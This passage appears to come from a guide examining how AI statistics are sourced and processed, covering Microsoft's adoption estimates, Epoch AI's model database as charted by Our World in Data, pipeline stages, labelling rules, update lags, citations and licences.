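Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) is based on records of device activity rather than survey answers. Microsoft's software logs whether users visit any of 19 AI tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Microsoft's Copilot. The data come mainly from Windows computers and tablets, and exclude people with less than 90 minutes of recorded activity of any kind per month.

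Microsoft then scales the result up to each country's population aged 15 to 64. It adjusts for how common computers are, how much internet use happens on phones and how many users share data with the company. These adjustments matter most where few people own a computer. Windows users there are likely to be richer and better educated than the average phone user, and Microsoft has to infer the majority's behaviour from a small minority.

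Some countries have too little data even for that, so Microsoft assigns them the average of their region. Several countries in sub-Saharan Africa therefore have identical values. These values cannot be used to rank the countries, but on a map they look as reliable as the rest.

Our World in Data copies the world figure from Microsoft's report for the first quarter of 2026. It explains that a simple average of the countries would not reproduce this figure, because Microsoft weights by population and has filled in some countries with regional values. Suppose 10% of people use AI in a country of 9 million and 50% do in a country of 1 million. The simple average is 30%, but only 14% of the combined population are users. Our World in Data could apply population weights itself, but its result might still differ from Microsoft's, which would give readers two world figures from the same data. Copying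 avoids this but relies on a calculation that Our World in Data has not repeated.

A single visit is enough to count someone as a user, so the chart measures how many people use AI tools, not how much they rely on them. Microsoft published figures for the first and second halves of 2025, then for January to March 2026. People have fewer chances to visit a tool in three months than in six, so the latest figure may understate growth. The list of tools also leaves out Doubao, one of the most popular chatbots in China, so the Chinese figure is probably too low.

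Microsoft sells AI products, so it benefits if businesses and governments believe that others are adopting AI quickly. It has published its method in a technical paper, but outsiders cannot repeat the estimate without the company's usage data.

The Stanford HAI report ranks the United States 24th for generative AI adoption, at 28.3%, behind Singapore (61%) and the United Arab Emirates (64%). These appear to be Microsoft's own estimates for late 2025, in which case they don't independently confirm Microsoft's figures. The report also puts population adoption at 53% within three years. That figure almost certainly comes from a different kind of measure, because a world average of 53% would be close to impossible if only 23 countries were above 28.3%.

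### When two sources are really one

The AI Index and Our World in Data also both use Epoch AI's database for their figures on AI models, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) counts 50 American models and 30 Chinese ones for 2025, and credits Epoch AI under its charts of notable models. Similar numbers from Our World in Data would be evidence that both organisations handled the data correctly, but not that Epoch AI found the right models or judged them well.

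Besides supplying data to the AI Index, Epoch AI lists a joint report with it on the cost of developing AI, and includes short data analyses for it among its paid work in 2025. None of this is improper, and the AI Index openly thanks Epoch AI for its data. But a journalist who cites Our World in Data, the AI Index and Epoch AI for the growth of training compute may have only one source.

The AI Index also has ties to AI companies. Its steering committee includes people from Anthropic, Google and Salesforce, although the Index describes itself as independent.

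The investment figures from Quid and CSET are a better check on each other, because CSET's deals come from Crunchbase and Quid has its own database. But both depend heavily on what companies and investors make public, so a deal that nobody reports will be missing from both charts.

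## How the data is processed, updated and credited

Before charting a provider's data, Our World in Data processes it with public code from *etl*, its online repository with nearly 17,000 recorded changes. ETL stands for "extract, transform, load", the usual name for moving data from a source into a database. Our World in Data also publishes the instructions its staff follow, and its *Getting started* gives transparency and reproducibility as the reasons.

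### From Epoch AI's file to a chart

The pipeline has five stages, according to Our World in Data's *ETL steps*:

1. Snapshot: a script downloads the provider's file and stores a copy, because the provider could change or delete the original at any time. A small text file records the producer, the licence, the relevant dates and a checksum, which reveals whether the copy has changed.
2. Meadow: the code puts the copy into a common table format.
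3. Garden: staff look for outliers, standardise country names, calculate new quantities and improve the descriptions. Most of the work happens here.
4. Grapher: the code adapts the table to the database behind the charts.
5. Export: the code passes the data on to more complex products, such as charts with menus.

For notable models, the snapshot is a CSV file (a plain-text table) from Epoch AI. On 2 May 2026, that file had 1,011 models and 47 columns, according to *Data Dictionary*, the documentation of a personal project that uses the same file. In August 2026, the main table that Our World in Data made from it had only eight columns: the model's name, its publication date in two formats, its subject area, the type of developer, the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the training compute. The table did not include Epoch AI's confidence ratings or its notes on each estimate.

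Our World in Data also makes other tables from the file, such as yearly counts of models by type of developer. Another table adds trend lines, which Our World in Data fits itself. This table stores the ends of the lines as extra rows, with labels such as "4.3x/year between 2010–2026" in place of a model's name. It had 12 more rows than the main table, so counting its rows slightly overstates the number of models.

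### What "major processing" means

The credit line under the charts reads "with major processing by Our World in Data". Our World in Data's *Metadata reference* defines processing as minor if staff have only renamed things, multiplied values by a constant or dropped missing values. Anything else is major, including adding up countries, dividing one indicator by another and joining two series, so the credit line does not necessarily mean that staff have revised Epoch AI's estimates.

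The label therefore describes the kind of operation, not how much the numbers changed. Converting FLOP to petaFLOP divides every value by 10^15 but counts as minor. Counting the models that companies released each year is major, even though it changes no entries in Epoch AI's database. Our World in Data describes no changes to the compute estimates, so a reader who doubts an estimate can start with Epoch AI's reasoning.

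### Two rules for sorting models

Epoch AI lists one or more methods for each training compute figure. To colour the models on its chart, Our World in Data reduces these methods to two labels:

| Methods listed by Epoch AI | Label on the chart |
|---|---|
| Reported | Reported by the developer |
| Reported and hardware | Reported by the developer |
| Operation counting | Estimated by Epoch AI |
| Benchmarks | Estimated by Epoch AI |
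| None recorded yet | Estimated by Epoch AI |

A compute figure gets the first label if "Reported" is among the methods listed for it, even if there are others. Suppose that, out of 100 models, 30 list only "Reported", 20 list it with another method and 50 list only other methods. The chart would show 50% of the figures as reported, whereas a stricter rule that required "Reported" to be the only method would show 30%. The chart's rule makes sense if the second method was just a check on the developer's figure, but it is misleading if the developer reported the compute for one part of the training and Epoch AI estimated the rest.

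The colours are also a poor guide to accuracy. A count based on a developer's published parameters and training data can be quite precise, but it gets the same label as a rough estimate from benchmark scores. The few models with no recorded method are also labelled as estimates, though some of their developers may have reported the figure.

The second rule affects Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication*, which counts models from companies, universities and other developers. When Epoch AI lists several types of organisation for a model, Our World in Data combines them, for example into "Academia and industry collaboration". It puts any combination with fewer than 20 notable models into "Other" and labels models with no listed type "Not specified".

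This keeps the chart readable, but a small group can appear or disappear because of one model. Suppose "Other" contains 60 models, including 19 from collaborations between companies and government laboratories. If Epoch AI adds one more such model, the group reaches 20 and gets its own category, while "Other" falls to 41. If the threshold applies to the total for all years, as the wording suggests, the lines for past years will change too. A reader comparing old and new versions could mistake the drop in "Other" for a decline in unusual developers.

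The chart's notes also contain two definitions of a collaboration that can conflict. Epoch AI counts a model as a collaboration only if at least 30% of its authors come from each type of organisation. If nine authors work at a company and one at a university, the model is classified as industry. But Our World in Data's rule would count the same model as a collaboration if Epoch AI's entry lists both types of organisation. It is unclear from the notes which rule applies, so small changes in the share of collaborations deserve little weight.

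Our World in Data's instructions require staff to add a public note whenever they make important editorial decisions during processing. The data file for *Annual number of AI systems by researcher affiliation* (2025) shows that Our World in Data had reduced Epoch AI's six types of developer to four by September 2025. The affiliation chart's April 2026 version had no note on this grouping, and neither did the July version, but the chart had one by late November.

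Our World in Data's chart *Number of large-scale AI systems released per year* covers models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. It counts a model once in every subject area it belongs to, so the counts for all areas can add up to more than the number of models. The table of notable models instead has a single "Multiple domains" category for models that belong to more than one area.

### How old the data can be

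Epoch AI updates its download file every day. Our World in Data fetches it periodically, so its charts are usually somewhat behind. In September 2025, Our World in Data described its updates as monthly, but archived pages show that the gaps can be longer. The table below uses the pages already mentioned and archived versions of two more Our World in Data charts, *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025) and *Datapoints used to train notable artificial intelligence systems*.

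| Chart | Date of page | Data retrieved | Age of data | Next update expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5 September 2025 | 5 September 2025 | 0 days | October 2025 |
| Training data | 10 December 2025 | 9 October 2025 | 62 days | January 2026 |
| Large-scale models | 17 April 2026 | 7 March 2026 | 41 days | May 2026 |
| Type of developer | 29 April 2026 | 17 April 2026 | 12 days | May 2026 |
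| Type of developer | 7 July 2026 | 11 June 2026 | 26 days | August 2026 |
| Training data | 19 August 2026 | 19 August 2026 | 0 days | September 2026 |
| Notable AI models | 2 December 2026 | 26 November 2026 | 6 days | January 2027 |

In every row, the expected date of the next update is the month that falls 31 days after the date of the page, however old the data was. The version of the Notable AI models page that Our World in Data archived on 27 November 2026 listed December, and the version of 2 December listed January, although both used data from 26 November. The software seems to recalculate the date whenever it rebuilds a page, so the date is not a firm commitment, and a chart could be months out of date and still show an update expected in about a month.

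Our World in Data runs a program that checks for new data every day. According to its *Auto regular updates*, the program opens a pull request, a proposed change to the code or data, for each enrolled dataset that needs one. Our World in Data says that staff can review these proposals before they take effect, and that related datasets share one proposal. Epoch AI's data probably goes through this system, because the August update covered the model database together with FrontierMath results.

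According to Our World in Data, another tool compares the old and new data and posts the differences for the reviewer. In the update of 30 August 2026, it found the three additions, the removal of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, and a change in the subject area of Qwen 3.8 Max from "Language" to "Multiple domains".

The tool classed the loss of that single model, out of more than 1,000, as a large change because it gives any lost data the highest warning level. This is a good way to catch a broken download or an accidental deletion, but it can't catch an estimate that was wrong from the start, because the tool only compares Our World in Data's new version with its old one.

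### Why one page has several dates

The affiliation page shows "Last updated March 12, 2025" above data that Our World in Data retrieved on 26 November 2026. The March date matches the dataset's version number in the pipeline. Staff wrote that version of the processing steps in March 2025, and each later update runs new data through them without changing the number. A reader who relied on that line would think the data was 20 months older than it is.

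The version number also does not reliably show when the processing last changed. The merged chart of notable models and its rule for reported figures are newer than August 2026, but the page still has the March 2025 date. The retrieval date is the best guide to how current the data is.

Descriptions can also lag behind the data. On 5 September 2025, Our World in Data fetched new data from Epoch AI but still described the selection of models using wording from the 2022 paper by Sevilla and colleagues. A script can fetch the numbers, but staff fill in these descriptions largely by hand.

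Charts with yearly counts carry a warning that the current year is incomplete, but Epoch AI's delays in adding models also affect the previous year. By March 2026, the warning had moved from 2025 to 2026, although some models from late 2025 could easily still have been missing.

### The merging of older charts

Training compute, parameters and training data used to have separate charts. The parameter chart still had its own page on 17 April 2026, according to the citation in *Parameters in notable artificial intelligence systems* (Giattino, Mathieu and colleagues, 2023). The training data chart was still separate on 19 August. By 27 November, the training data chart's old address opened a single chart called "Notable AI models", with one menu for choosing the quantity and another for the colours.

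Old links still work, but they may not show exactly what they did originally. Our World in Data's old address for the parameter chart now opens the merged chart, with parameters selected and the models coloured by country. But the text that loads with the page, including the suggested citation, describes training compute. Someone who copies the citation without checking could credit a figure on model size to a dataset called "Computation used to train notable AI models".

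An older version of Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* warned readers to compare models only within the same field, because a data point is an image for vision models, a word for language models and a timestep for games. The text that now loads from the old address doesn't include this warning, though the interactive part of the chart may.

The units also changed, from petaFLOP in the old compute charts to FLOP in the merged one. LongCat-2.0's value was about 10 billion in the old unit and should be about 10^25 in the new one. Combining an old download with a new one requires converting the values to the same unit first.

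### Credit and licences

Our World in Data's short citation, for use where space is limited, is "Epoch AI (2026) – with major processing by Our World in Data". The full citation adds the chart's title, the name of Epoch AI's original dataset and a link to an archived copy of the page. Until at least August 2026, the dataset's name in full citations was "Parameter, Compute and Data Trends in Machine Learning". It is now "Data on AI Models", the name Epoch AI asks people to use.

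The full citation also contains the word "retrieved", but there it means the day the reader opened the page. In one example, the date is 3 December 2026 in the citation, 2 December for the archived copy and 26 November for the data. To show how recent the numbers are, an author would need to add the November date.

The archived copy is the best protection against later changes. Our World in Data (2026) links each archived page to the live page and any previous version, so readers can check what a chart contained when someone cited it, even if Epoch AI has since revised the figures.

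Data from outside providers keeps the provider's licence. This is simple for Epoch AI's database, which is CC BY, but can be less clear in other cases. Under Our World in Data's internal rules, an indicator with minor processing takes the strictest licence among its sources, but one with major processing gets CC BY. So a provider's national figures could be under a stricter licence than the regional totals that Our World in Data calculates from them. Anyone who plans to republish data commercially should check the provider's terms.

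If a provider has not stated a licence, staff temporarily assume CC BY and contact the provider before publishing. If nobody replies within a few days, two named colleagues decide what to do.

### What copying loses

Other publications often reuse Our World in Data's charts, and information can be lost each time a chart is copied. The TIME magazine article *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down* (Henshall, 2023) used a chart of training compute credited to "Epoch via Our World in Data". This credit is better than those on many copies because it names both organisations, but it has no retrieval date, so a reader cannot tell which version of the database the numbers came from.

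The chart's note gives error margins of a factor of 2 for most models and 5 for some recent ones. Epoch AI's current margins are wider, from a factor of 3 to about 30. Henshall puts GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 operations. With a margin of 5, the true value would lie between about 4 × 10^24 and 10^26, so the top of the range would be 25 times the bottom. Epoch AI now rates GPT-4 "Speculative", which has a margin of about 30, so the top would be more than 900 times the bottom.

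Henshall may not have made a mistake, because Epoch AI adopted its present margins in 2024, after the article appeared. TIME has since corrected the article's figure for the years between an early neural network and GPT-4, but its editors would have no particular reason to notice that Epoch AI had changed its margins.

Our World in Data's own articles go out of date in the same way, because a number typed into an article does not change when the database does. An endnote to Roser's 2022 history of AI gives PaLM's training compute as 2.7 billion petaFLOP, but uses the main text's 2.5 billion to compare PaLM with AlexNet. With 2.7 billion, the ratio would be about 5.7 million instead of 5.3 million. Roser's claim of "more than 5 million" is right with either figure, and the 8% discrepancy is small compared with the usual uncertainty of these estimates.

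Our World in Data also describes PaLM in that article as one of the systems with the most training compute to date. That was true in 2022, but Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about 200 times as much. The interactive chart linked in the article therefore no longer matches the text.

Our World in Data makes such problems easier to trace than most publishers do. Readers can download a chart's data with a file describing its sources, inspect the code and look up archived pages. Programs can also fetch the current data, so a website can show live figures instead of a fixed copy. These tools don't correct copies that people have already made, and few readers of a magazine article will look for the original.

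### Uncertainty and corrections

The notes under the Notable AI models chart quote Epoch AI's 90% intervals in full, but Our World in Data describes no way of showing them on the chart. In August 2026, the table behind the older charts had no column for confidence ratings, so it could not have supported this. Colouring the models by whether their figures are reported or estimated partly makes up for the missing intervals, but it has the weaknesses described above, and the dot for a guess can still look as precise as the dot for a well-documented model.

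Epoch AI does slightly better on its own graph, where it marks speculative models with a small question mark. Our World in Data could do something similar by keeping one more column from Epoch AI's file. For now, readers have to look up a model's rating in Epoch AI's database.

Epoch AI asks anyone who finds a mistake in its database to report it by email. After Epoch AI corrects the entry, the new value appears in Our World in Data's charts at their next update, which could be the following day or two months later. If the error comes from Our World in Data's processing, such as a wrong category, Our World in Data's staff have to fix the code.

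Corrections can be hard to notice because the charts do not highlight them. Someone who used the chart in mid-August 2026 and returned in September would have had to compare the two versions to discover that DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 was gone. Epoch AI's changelog covers changes to fields and definitions, and Our World in Data's comparison reports list revised entries.
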